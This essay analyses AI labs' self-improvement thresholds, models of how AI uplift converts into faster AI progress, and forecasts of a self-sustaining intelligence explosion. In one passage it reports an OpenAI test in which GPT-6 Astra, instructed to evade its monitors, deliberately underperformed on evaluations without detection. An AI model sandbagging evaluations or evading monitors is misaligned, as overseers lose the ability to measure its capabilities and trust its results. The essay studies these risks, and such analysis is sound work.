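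OpenAI's High level is of little use for judging the pace of progress, but OpenAI also published results for the GPT-6.2 models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. thezvi found too few data points to tell whether progress was on the old trend or above it. A fivefold speed-up lasting for months would probably be visible even with so few points.

Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither of the company's levels for machine-learning research. That judgement is a year old, and OpenAI and Anthropic have changed their positions since then, so it is weak evidence about Google's newer models.

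Anthropic said on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold, based on expected progress. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that five days earlier, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish had promised an analysis "in the coming weeks" of where the company stood against its policy. OpenAI judged how much one released model helps researchers, whereas Anthropic judged how fast the whole company will progress, and either judgement could be true of a laboratory without the other.

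### Testing ability or watching the pace

The advantage of a threshold based on ability is that a company can check whether a model meets it before releasing the model. OpenAI uses five tests for self-improvement. Besides the debugging test, a model has to write fast code for OpenAI's own chips, speed up the training of a small language model, improve an existing model within five hours on a single chip, and compete in machine-learning contests. The tests produce scores that are easy to compare. The training-speed score, for instance, is the share of training time saved. The best human solution saves 72.38%, which makes training about 3.6 times as fast.

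None of these tests directly measures the effect on every researcher in the company, which is what OpenAI's High level describes. OpenAI concedes that success at speeding up a small training run does not show that a model could design and operate a full-scale one. thezvi doubts that the tests alone give a great picture but considers them good enough when combined with experience from internal use. That seems right, but relying on such experience gives up some of the advantage of testing early, because a company gains it only after its researchers start working with the model.

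Tests also have to be replaced. OpenAI introduced the current set with GPT-5.6 to replace one test on which models were approaching the maximum score and another that included problems no model could solve under the test conditions. A capable model might also hide its ability. When OpenAI set out to make GPT-6 Astra evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught. This shows what the model can do under instruction and is no evidence that it held back in the research tests, but it makes a low score less reassuring.

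Even a perfect test of an AI's ability would leave the pace of research uncertain. A brilliant AI researcher may speed up research very little in a laboratory without spare chips, while thousands of copies of a merely competent one could speed it up in a laboratory that mainly lacks engineers. Setting the threshold on pace avoids this guesswork because pace is the danger being measured.

On 5 November, 16 weeks after the date in question, METR published its view that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold. If the pace had doubled by July, Anthropic made more than seven months of progress at the old pace in those 16 weeks. The evidence is also hard for outsiders to check, since much of it concerns unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR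 had found most informative. Anyone with access to a public model can give it a coding test, but METR needed Anthropic's permission to study the company's pace, and readers have to take much of the result on trust.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI's Critical level doesn't define a generational improvement, a way to recognise equivalent progress, or the number of months in "several". These omissions are awkward because measurability is one of OpenAI's own criteria for tracking a risk. The essay also criticises both of the level's indicators for coming too late, the leading one because it requires a model that already does AI research better than the best people. The criticism about lateness is fair of the Critical level alone, but OpenAI created the High level to give earlier warning and has now used it. OpenAI has no threshold between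 a good assistant for each researcher and a fivefold pace of progress, and the imaginary laboratory above falls into that gap.

The same essay criticizes OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 because self-improvement was the only tracked category without outside evaluators. Little had changed by September. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports outside evaluations of biological abilities by SecureBio, a nonprofit, and of hacking abilities by Irregular, a security company, but only its own tests of self-improvement. The essay proposes that development should halt when an independent body judges that a model's time horizon at a 50% success rate, as METR measures it, has passed two months. This threshold would be far clearer than "superhuman", but it would still be a threshold for ability, with no direct connection to the pace of progress. Applying it would also require assembling enough tasks that take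 a skilled person two months and establishing how long people need for them.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed capability thresholds that would apply across the industry, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. To place models on a common scale, OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is closely related to training loss and, like it, is a weak guide to what a model can do. But a laboratory can measure it during training, and if every company used the same text, their rates of progress would be directly comparable, which the present definitions do not allow.

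## How much faster must researchers work for progress to double?

Comparing OpenAI's High level with Anthropic's dramatic acceleration requires converting an uplift into an acceleration factor. The acceleration factor is much smaller because AI speeds up only part of a researcher's work, researchers have to wait for chips to test new ideas, and thinking faster doesn't make bigger training runs possible sooner. Several published estimates put the uplift needed to double the pace of progress between about five and ten. Anthropic has suggested about 40, and under some assumptions no uplift would be enough.

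### The work that AI does not speed up

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours and AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to 8, but the other 20 remain, so the project takes 28 hours and runs about 3.6 times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl put forward in the 1960s to show the limits of adding processors to a computer:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}$$

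where $p$ is the share of the work that gets faster and $k$ is how many times faster it gets. Even if AI did its 80 hours of work instantly, the project would still take 20 hours, a speed-up of 5.

The laboratory would gain more by finding another 10 hours of work that AI can do. At ten times the speed, AI would do 90 hours of work in 9. With the other 10 hours, the project would take 19 hours, a speed-up of 5.3. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds an economic model on the difference between more efficient AI, which gets more research out of the same chips, and more capable AI, which shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do.

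Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions, but in practice researchers write more code when it becomes easier to produce. Kwa (2026), in a note that some of his colleagues at METR dispute, considers researchers who used to spend half their time coding. If extra code is useless without matching progress on everything else, their uplift can never exceed 2, as in Amdahl's law. If extra code is useful even without that progress, their uplift can exceed 2. In the simplest version of Kwa's model, eight times as much code makes a researcher 2.8 times as productive. Amdahl's law therefore fits a fixed project better than a researcher's whole job.

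Even for a whole job, people use "uplift" to mean different things. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an April 2026 post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, distinguishes serial from parallel acceleration. A ninefold serial acceleration is as useful as everyone at the company doing everything nine times as fast. A ninefold parallel acceleration is as useful as having nine times as many similar people, which helps much less because they have to coordinate and some steps can't start until others finish. A laboratory that runs thousands of copies of an AI researcher gets mostly parallel labour, so its uplift in speed is much smaller than the number of copies.

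### From a doubled pace to a ninefold uplift

In the example from Anthropic's policy, doubling the pace of progress while training compute keeps tripling requires a 27-fold gain from algorithms instead of a threefold one, which is three times the old rate on a logarithmic scale. That multiple depends on $s$, the share of baseline progress that came from algorithms, measured on the same scale. In Anthropic's example, $s$ is one half. Doubling the pace requires an extra year's worth of progress, and algorithms have to supply all of it on top of their usual share, so they have to improve at $(1+s)/s$ times the old rate. Redwood Research puts $s$ at about two-thirds, which lowers the multiple from 3 to 2.5.

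Tripling the rate of algorithmic progress takes at least three times the research effort, and research effort depends on both labour and experiments. A common way to model the combination is a Cobb–Douglas function, which economists have long used to describe how workers and machines together produce goods:

$$R = L^{a} \times E^{1-a}$$

Here $R$ is research effort, $L$ is labour (including the help researchers get from AI), and $E$ is experiment compute. The exponent $a$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on labour. If $a$ is 0.5, 1% more labour adds about 0.5% to research effort. Because the exponents add up to 1, doubling both inputs doubles the effort.

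With equal weights, research effort is the square root of labour times experiment compute. Doubling labour alone raises it by only 41%. Tripling it, with no more experiment compute than the laboratory would have had anyway, takes nine times the labour. The two steps together convert an uplift $U$ into an acceleration factor:

$$\text{acceleration factor} = (1-s) + s \times U^{a}$$

The term $1-s$ is the contribution of training compute, which keeps growing at its old pace. If $s$ and $a$ are both one half, an uplift of 9 gives an acceleration factor of 2. If AI doubles researchers' productivity, an uplift of 2, the factor is about 1.2, so capabilities advance only about a fifth faster.

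The required uplift is very sensitive to the weight on labour:

| Weight on labour ($a$) | Uplift needed if algorithms supply half of baseline progress | Uplift needed if they supply two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 39 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 6.3 |
| 0.55 | 7.4 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 4.8 | 3.7 |

Redwood Research uses a weight of 0.55, and estimates that researchers must work 5.3 times as fast for progress to double, though it also finds weights of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. It made the estimate to interpret a survey in which Anthropic's staff put their uplift from Claude Mythos Preview at about four times. If that uplift were real, progress would be about 1.75 times as fast with a weight of 0.55. It would be 1.3 times as fast with a weight of 0.3, and 2.1 times as fast, just past the threshold, with a weight of 0.7.

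Other estimates of the required uplift are higher. As Redwood understands it, a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about 8. Anthropic wrote that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, or around 40. Redwood thinks a real uplift of 40 would far more than double the pace, and suggests that the survey answers may not correspond to any exact notion of uplift. That may be right, but 40 is also close to the 39 in the table, which combines the example in Anthropic's policy with a weight that Redwood does not rule out. Kwa noted in July that Anthropic's method was not public, so it is hard to tell whether Redwood and Anthropic disagree about anything other than the value of one exponent.

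Kwa calculates, using Redwood's weight of 0.55, that researchers would have to work about 3.5 times as fast to double the speed of AI research. Anthropic's threshold concerns capabilities, which also depend on training compute, so the comparable figure is 5.3.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests estimating the weights from a laboratory's accounts. If an extra dollar yields more research when spent on chips than on salaries, the laboratory should move money from salaries to chips until the two yield the same. At that point, the weight on labour equals labour's share of research spending. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. A weight of one third would raise the required uplift to 27 in the policy's example. But the estimate concerns the cost of training models,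 not research alone, and a company's spending reflects its beliefs about the value of its chips and staff, which may be wrong.

Experiment compute may also depart from its usual trend, because AI researchers run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. That share must have started below 1%, so the increase is less dramatic than it sounds, but it cannot continue at that rate for long without displacing other uses. If a laboratory moved a quarter of its experiment chips to running AI researchers, the required uplift would rise from 9 to 12. If it instead had three times as many experiment chips as it normally would, an uplift of 3 would be enough, though AI would then account for only part of the faster progress.

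### Cotra's estimate for Anthropic

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers how much faster Anthropic's researchers are working from METR's finding that the company's pace has roughly doubled. She estimates that doubling the pace requires compute multipliers to grow perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. She widens this to 2 to 3 times, because METR's estimate is uncertain and AI may not account for the whole speed-up. Assuming that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, she squares the range and gets an uplift of 4 to 9.

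That would be the uplift needed at the start of the faster period. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so working faster means the remaining ones get harder sooner. Growth in staff and chips made up for this at the old pace but doesn't at the new one, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising to stop progress from slowing again.

A hypothetical case shows how quickly the required uplift can rise. Algorithms normally become three times as efficient in a year, each further gain gets harder in proportion to the efficiency already reached, and growth in staff and chips exactly offsets the added difficulty. AI then doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, which takes an uplift of 4 with equal weights. After six months, algorithms are 3 times as efficient as at the start, compared with 1.7 times at the old pace. The next gain is therefore 1.7 times as hard as it would have been. Maintaining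 the doubled pace now takes about 3.5 times as much research effort as there would be without AI, which requires an uplift of 12.

After several months of faster progress at Anthropic, Cotra guesses that doubling progress now requires a serial uplift of about 10, as if every researcher lived through ten days for each day that passes outside. A much higher or lower figure would not surprise her. She doubts that hiring any number of people could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

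Cotra notes that her figure of 10 is surprisingly close to the uplift of about 12 that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. The agreement only weakly supports either number. According to Infobae, METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people answered them with little effort. Cotra's figure depends heavily on the assumption of equal weights. With a weight of 0.7 on labour, a compute-multiplier speed-up of 2 to 3 times would need an uplift of about 3 to 5 at the start, while a weight of 0.3 would raise that to 10 to 39.

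### If labour cannot replace chips

Under the Cobb–Douglas model, enough labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. With equal weights, a laboratory that lost 99% of its experiment compute could progress at the same rate if its researchers worked a hundred times as fast. Many in the field doubt this. Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the shortage of compute one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI could keep accelerating its own progress without more hardware. Interviewers for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* asked AI researchers what would limit progress if AI supplied abundant research labour, and most named the time experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips, so more thinking would not speed up progress enormously.

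A more general model allows for this. It has a constant *elasticity of substitution*, written $\sigma$, which measures how easily one input can replace the other:

$$R = \left(a L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-a) E^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Labour and experiment compute are measured as multiples of their levels without AI. When $\sigma$ is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function. Above 1, they are substitutes, and either can largely replace the other. Below 1, they are complements, like bicycle frames and wheels, and adding only one of them eventually stops helping. At 0, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiment compute.

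With equal weights and a $\sigma$ of 0.5, nine times the labour raises research effort only 1.8 times, and infinite labour would only double it. The arithmetic is the same as in Amdahl's law when half of the work gets no faster. The following figures all assume equal weights and unchanged experiment compute:

| Elasticity of substitution ($\sigma$) | Uplift needed to triple research effort | Limit on research effort from labour alone |
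|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 5.8 | None |
| 1 | 9 | None |
| 0.89 | 11 | About 300 times |
| 0.8 | 14 | 16 times |
| 0.5 | Impossible | 2 times |
| 0 | Impossible | No gain |

Whether $\sigma$ is slightly above or slightly below 1 makes little difference to how much faster researchers must work for progress to double. Doubling becomes impossible only when $\sigma$ is below about 0.6. Whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements matters far more for whether progress could keep accelerating, because that requires research effort to grow without limit.

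In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate $\sigma$ from wages, compute prices, staff numbers and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their data covered 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs should increase its compute per employee by $\sigma$%. Whitfill and Wu estimated this relationship in two ways.

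When they measured compute as raw calculation, they found a $\sigma$ of 2.58, which means that labour and compute substitute easily for each other. They then measured it as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its leading models, reasoning that larger models need larger tests, and found a $\sigma$ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A $\sigma$ of zero would mean that faster researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

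The results differ so much because calculation became far cheaper relative to wages, but leading models grew even faster, so the price of an experiment at the size of a leading model rose faster than wages. In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. This suggests that they were using compute to replace labour if it was getting cheaper, or that they had no choice but to pay if experiments were getting more expensive.

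Neither result deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they admit that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate falls to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently, which changes labour and compute from substitutes to mild complements.

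There is still no good measurement. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive and doubt that anyone knows the right form of the function. Ideally, they write, laboratories would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare the results. That would be expensive, so they suggest varying AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) avoids the problem by treating experiment compute as the only input to algorithmic progress. On that assumption, no uplift could speed up progress, but the paper adopts it mainly because it is plausible and keeps the model simple.

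Better researchers get more out of each experiment, which is the best reply to the worry about chips. They can drop bad ideas before testing them, design tests that settle a question at once, and learn from small models what others could learn only from large ones. Whitfill and Wu's second version includes a term for this last skill. If researchers can trust results from models a thousandth of the full size, they can run a thousand experiments with the compute that one full-size experiment would use. Whitfill and Wu hold the term constant, but AI might improve it, which would have the same effect as buying more chips. The improvement would not have to be large. Even with a $\sigma$ of 0.5, an uplift of 9 would triple research effort if AI also made each unit of experiment compute 1.8 times as informative.

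Whitfill and Wu point out that more efficient algorithms would not help in the same way. Such algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need, but they also make the leading models more powerful, so the experiments remain as far behind those models as before.

Small experiments may also miss important improvements. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and others, which found that algorithms for the main training run improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the scale of leading models but only 1.5 at small scale. If the most valuable improvements work only at large scale, researchers need large experiments to find them and large training runs to benefit from them. In that case, algorithms might not improve by the factor of 27 while training compute only triples. But researchers may have favoured methods that suit large models because their companies kept building larger ones.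 With fewer new chips, they might have looked for other improvements and found them.

Even if AI takes over the research completely, the pace of progress might not double. Forethought estimated that full automation would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. In the policy's example, where software supplies half of the progress, capabilities would advance 4.5 times as fast at the median and only 1.5 times as fast at the low end.

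## Would a faster pace keep accelerating?

A laboratory that doubles its pace may stay at the new pace, fall back to the old one, or keep getting faster. METR's finding about Anthropic doesn't show which will happen, because it covers only past progress. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports METR's estimate that about 80% of the acceleration could be due to greater use of AI in research. Even a share of 100% would not mean that the acceleration will continue. It would continue only if better AI added so much to research that each improvement took less time than the last. Cunningham and colleagues call this *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which the growth rate rises as the technology improves, with no extra staff or chips from outside.

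A one-time boost to research speeds up progress only temporarily. Suppose again that a laboratory's algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, with growth in staff and chips just offsetting the rising difficulty of finding improvements. The laboratory then gets an AI assistant that triples its research effort but never improves. In the first year, its algorithms become 7 times as efficient instead of the usual 3. Efficiency then grows by a factor of 3.6 in the second year and 3.2 in the third, because the laboratory has already found many of the improvements it would otherwise have found later. It ends up about a year ahead of its original schedule, progressing at the same rate as before the boost.

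A speed-up can be dangerous without causing further speed-ups. Ord points out that if AI made progress ten times as fast and the pace then held steady, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

### The growth equation

Most models of the feedback loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = k \, R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

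Here $A$ is software efficiency, which doubles when a laboratory needs half as much training compute for the same capability. $\dot{A}$ is the rate at which $A$ increases, so $\dot{A}/A$ is its growth rate. $R$ is research effort, and $k$ is a constant that sets the units. The exponent $\lambda$ (lambda) measures how much doing more research at once helps. It is usually at most 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. The exponent $\beta$ (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as efficiency rises.

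If people do the research and their number stays the same, any $\beta$ above zero makes growth slow down. The loop appears when AI does the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so $R$ grows in proportion to $A$:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = k' A^{\lambda - \beta}$$

The new constant $k'$ includes the number of chips, which stays fixed. The growth rate now rises with efficiency if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, or in other words if

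$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} > 1$$

The ratio $r$ is the returns to research, roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. (Ord uses the same letter for $1 + \lambda - \beta$, which passes 1 at the same point.)

Three cases show how much depends on $r$. In each one, $\lambda$ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months.

| $\beta$ | $r$ | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Efficiency after three years |
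|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | Takes 0.71 times as long | 68 times the starting level |
| 1 | 1 | Takes the same time | 8 times |
| 2 | 0.5 | Takes twice as long | 4 times |

In the first case, successive doublings take 12, 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into about 41 months, so efficiency would reach infinity in the fourth year. In the last case, the laboratory still improves, but by the same absolute amount each year.

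These cases assume that research needs only AI labour. If it also needs experiments and the laboratory gets no more chips for them, extra AI researchers help less. In the Cobb–Douglas model, research effort grows as labour to the power $a$, the weight on labour, so the effective $\lambda$ becomes $a\lambda$. With a weight of one half, progress in the first case no longer accelerates, and efficiency keeps doubling every 12 months. For progress to accelerate, $r$ would have to exceed 2 instead of 1. If chips and labour are complements, the effective $\lambda$ keeps falling as the number of AI researchers grows, and the acceleration eventually ends whatever $r$ was at the start.

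### Why no laboratory reaches infinity

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects AI capabilities to become literally infinite. A model of runaway growth can describe part of the path well and then fail when a factor it omits starts to matter. For example, if a program already gets half of a chip's possible performance, better code can at most double its speed.

Ord's own contribution is to account for *generation time*, the time it takes to get from one AI system to the improved system it helps build. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but a laboratory has to finish training a model before that model can do any research. Ord proves that progress can reach infinity in a finite time only if generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If generation time has a minimum above zero, progress can't reach infinity in a finite time, however much each generation improves on the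 last.

Suppose that a generation doubles efficiency and cannot take less than three months. In the case with $r = 2$, the laboratory reaches that limit at the fifth doubling. From then on efficiency grows by a steady factor of 16 a year, compared with 2 at the start, and never becomes infinite. The limit does little to slow the first three years, in which efficiency rises by a factor of about 54, compared with 68 in the model without a limit.

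Ord thinks a similar sequence is plausible for AI as a whole. Progress would start at the steady rate people can manage, accelerate as AI shortened the loop, continue at a much higher steady rate, and then level off. The laboratory could also use some of its gains to shorten training runs instead of building stronger models, a possibility Ord finds in earlier work by Eth and Davidson. None of the three expects that to go on indefinitely.

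The same analysis implies that an explosion would be hard to recognise. Capability growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third would look like the start of one. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, capability would never reach infinity. Ord concludes that a measured $r$ above 1 is evidence for an explosion but cannot confirm one, and that a value below 1 cannot rule one out.

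The equation may also understate AI's effect, because it only accounts for adding more AI researchers of the same quality, and a laboratory could also make them smarter. Ord therefore describes it as a model of exploding efficiency, not intelligence, and as something of a lower bound.

### Estimates of r

In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, companies have had to keep increasing their research effort to maintain steady progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite two studies that find the same for software: a 2024 survey of methods by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, and a later analysis by Eth and Davidson. With a fixed amount of human research, software progress would not accelerate by itself. These findings show only that $\beta$ is above zero, and whether the loop keeps accelerating depends on whether $\beta$ is also above $\lambda$. Eth and Davidson (2025) conclude in *Will AI R&D Automation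 Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated the research.

When efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily for some time, $r$ is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithms became three times as efficient each year. To measure effort, they combine the staff of leading laboratories, which grew two- to threefold a year, with the world's stock of AI chips, which grew about 3.3-fold. They round the growth in effort to threefold a year, which gives an $r$ of 1, the borderline value.

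Research effort is the less controversial half of that ratio. The estimates of algorithmic progress differ much more, partly because some cover only *pretraining*, the main training run, and others include everything done afterwards. The following values of $r$ come from combining the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list with a threefold yearly growth in effort:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied $r$ |
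|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining of leading models | 0.8 |
| 3 times | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | All stages of training | 1.1 |
| 10 times | All stages of training | 2.1 |

The published figures thus include a loop that fades quickly and one that accelerates faster than the first case above. The estimate of 10 is the most recent, but training compute for models since 2024 is uncertain, and without it nobody can separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more chips. The method also assumes steady growth, so it becomes unreliable in the case where the answer matters most, when AI has already started to accelerate research.

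A high rate of algorithmic progress does not by itself show that progress will keep accelerating. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* describes falling prices and rapid gains on particular tests as a normal technological process, in which labs work on whatever current methods can improve. The value of $r$ depends on how much effort those gains required.

### Is the loop strong enough today?

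The equation for full automation assumes that research effort doubles whenever software efficiency does. While people still do much of the research, effort rises by less. Cunningham and colleagues account for this with a product of three terms, and the acceleration sustains itself if

$$r \times 6.5 \times x > 1$$

The 6.5 is the number of points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index when effective compute rises by a factor of about 2.7, so a doubling adds about 4.5 points. The last term, $x$, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point. With an $r$ of 1, $x$ has to exceed 0.15. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had raised its research productivity by more than 15%. At 15% per point, each doubling of software efficiency doubles research effort, which is what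 the simple equation requires.

To estimate the loop's strength, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear uplift at the start of this period. By 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold uplift, which works out to 9% growth per point. That gives the loop a strength of about 0.56, where 1 is the threshold. The paper concludes that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration but appear to be strengthening.

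The calculation's result depends on inputs that are little better than guesses. The fourfold uplift comes from a staff survey, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high. It also measures labour, which is only one part of research effort. If labour and experiments have equal weight, quadrupling labour only doubles research effort, and the strength of the loop falls to 0.28. But if algorithms improve tenfold a year, $r$ is 2.1, and the original calculation gives a strength of about 1.2. That reverses the conclusion, but only if we also accept the staff's figure as a measure of research effort.

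The gain in research effort per point may also have risen recently, which a 16-point average would not show. If each of the first eight points had added 4% and each of the last eight about 14%, the total would have been the same, but the loop would have come close to the threshold by the end. Cunningham and colleagues expect this kind of pattern because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

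In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September 2026, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam puts the loop much further from the threshold. He writes that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, which means its strength is now between 0.1 and 0.2 on the scale above. Cunningham and colleagues' formula gives 0.14, within this range, if the true uplift is 2 and labour and experiments have equal weights. Much of the difference between "nearly twice as strong" and "5 to 10 times as strong" can therefore come from how far one trusts what Anthropic's staff report.

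Naam also cites OpenAI's records of its internal research tasks. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time, and full automation would require them to chain together work that takes weeks or months. This is good evidence that full automation had not arrived, but weaker evidence about the loop, because a model that needs occasional correction can still multiply what a researcher gets done. Naam concedes that he may be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, calls himself agnostic and doubts that the question matters much in practice, since he expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike with or without an explosion.

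Both calculations predate METR's assessment of Anthropic and the informal polls in which Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 12. If those answers were comparable with the earlier ones, the rise from 4 to 12 would meet the 15% condition if it happened within about seven index points, or within three or four if labour and experiments are weighted equally. But the polls are weak evidence that the loop has become self-sustaining.

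Cunningham and colleagues do not appear to have revised their estimate since. The current version of their paper is dated 15 September 2026, seven weeks before METR published its assessment. METR's *Notes*, a list of short research updates, has entries up to 16 November but no new calculation. In the July announcement of the paper, also in *Notes*, Cunningham and colleagues called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

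### What could strengthen the loop, and what could stop it

The best argument for a stronger loop is that AI's share of the work is still growing. Chan and colleagues argue that as this share grows, each improvement in AI speeds up more of the research, which strengthens the loop even if $r$ stays the same. The share could grow quickly. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* summarises an earlier forecast by Davidson, in which AI takes a median of 2.9 years to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%, with an 80% range from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

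However, the effect ends once AI does everything, and it may stall earlier on tasks that AI does badly. If AI can improve only one of two processes that each account for half the cost of training a model, Amdahl's law limits the total saving to half. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting brief acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, and less with designing a new kind of model.

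*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. Agents contribute to frontier research, but so far they have picked only the low-hanging fruit. Their early success may be a poor guide to how they will do on harder problems. However, predictions about which tasks are out of AI's reach have often been wrong. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* notes that designing algorithms seemed one of the safer jobs until Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve began doing it. It suggests that people may keep other tasks for longer, such as negotiating to acquire a collection of undigitised scientific papers.

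Data could become scarce in other ways. Cunningham and colleagues cite the view that most algorithmic progress is progress in data. Filtering out poor text seems to help only once. The tasks that models practise on after pretraining are more promising, since AI systems could help design them and so produce some of the data they need.

Cunningham and colleagues also include economic loops in their model: better AI brings in revenue, the company spends it on chips and data, and those yield better AI. The strengths of the loops add up, so if the software loop had a strength of 0.56, the economic loops would need to supply only 0.44 to reach the threshold of 1. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also considers loops in which AI improves chip technology or increases chip production. An explosion would therefore still be possible even if the software loop faded by itself.

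These loops are slower because someone has to build factories, power supplies and data centres. They are also easier to interrupt. Local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Revenue also can't outgrow the economy forever, so at some point there may not be enough money for the next increase in compute.

Human review also takes time. Suppose a new model takes three months to train and one month to review. If AI shortens training to one month, review takes up half the cycle, and even instant training could then only halve the time between models. But a laboratory that feared a competitor could shorten the review or leave it to AI, which would remove this limit when models were changing fastest.

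Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be confined to certain abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that are useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the software loop to continue. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that automating AI research is not sufficient for superintelligence, a system far better than people in all areas. Naam expects superhuman AI in mathematics and parts of programming, where a computer can generate unlimited problems and check the answers, but does not expect superhuman judgement everywhere. The distinction may not last, because a narrow system could discover a method that lets models learn from far fewer examples, which would help in every field.

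### Superintelligence within a year?

Estimates of how much automation would speed up progress vary widely. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites an estimate, based on interviews with AI researchers, that automation could make progress 2 to 20 times as fast, while Davidson thinks capabilities could improve a thousandfold within one year. At the usual rate of algorithmic improvement, threefold a year, a thousandfold gain from software would take more than six years. In a 2025 pilot study by METR, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple in speed by 2029, and forecasters with strong records gave 8%.

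In response to METR's finding about Anthropic, Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". She reasons that better AI should speed up researchers more and more, and they already say they finish in a month what used to take them a year. She thinks the finding points, at least naively, to much earlier dates for superintelligence than most outside researchers have projected, including the team behind the scenario *AI 2027*, which was known for its early dates.

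A simple calculation, which is not Cotra's own, shows how a doubled pace could lead to such a forecast. Anthropic has made about two years of progress, at the old rate, in the past 12 months. If it makes the next two years' worth in 6 months, the two after that in 3, and so on, all further progress fits into one year. If each step takes 80% as long as the last instead of 50%, the same process takes four years. At 90%, it takes nine. At 100%, the pace stays at twice the old rate.

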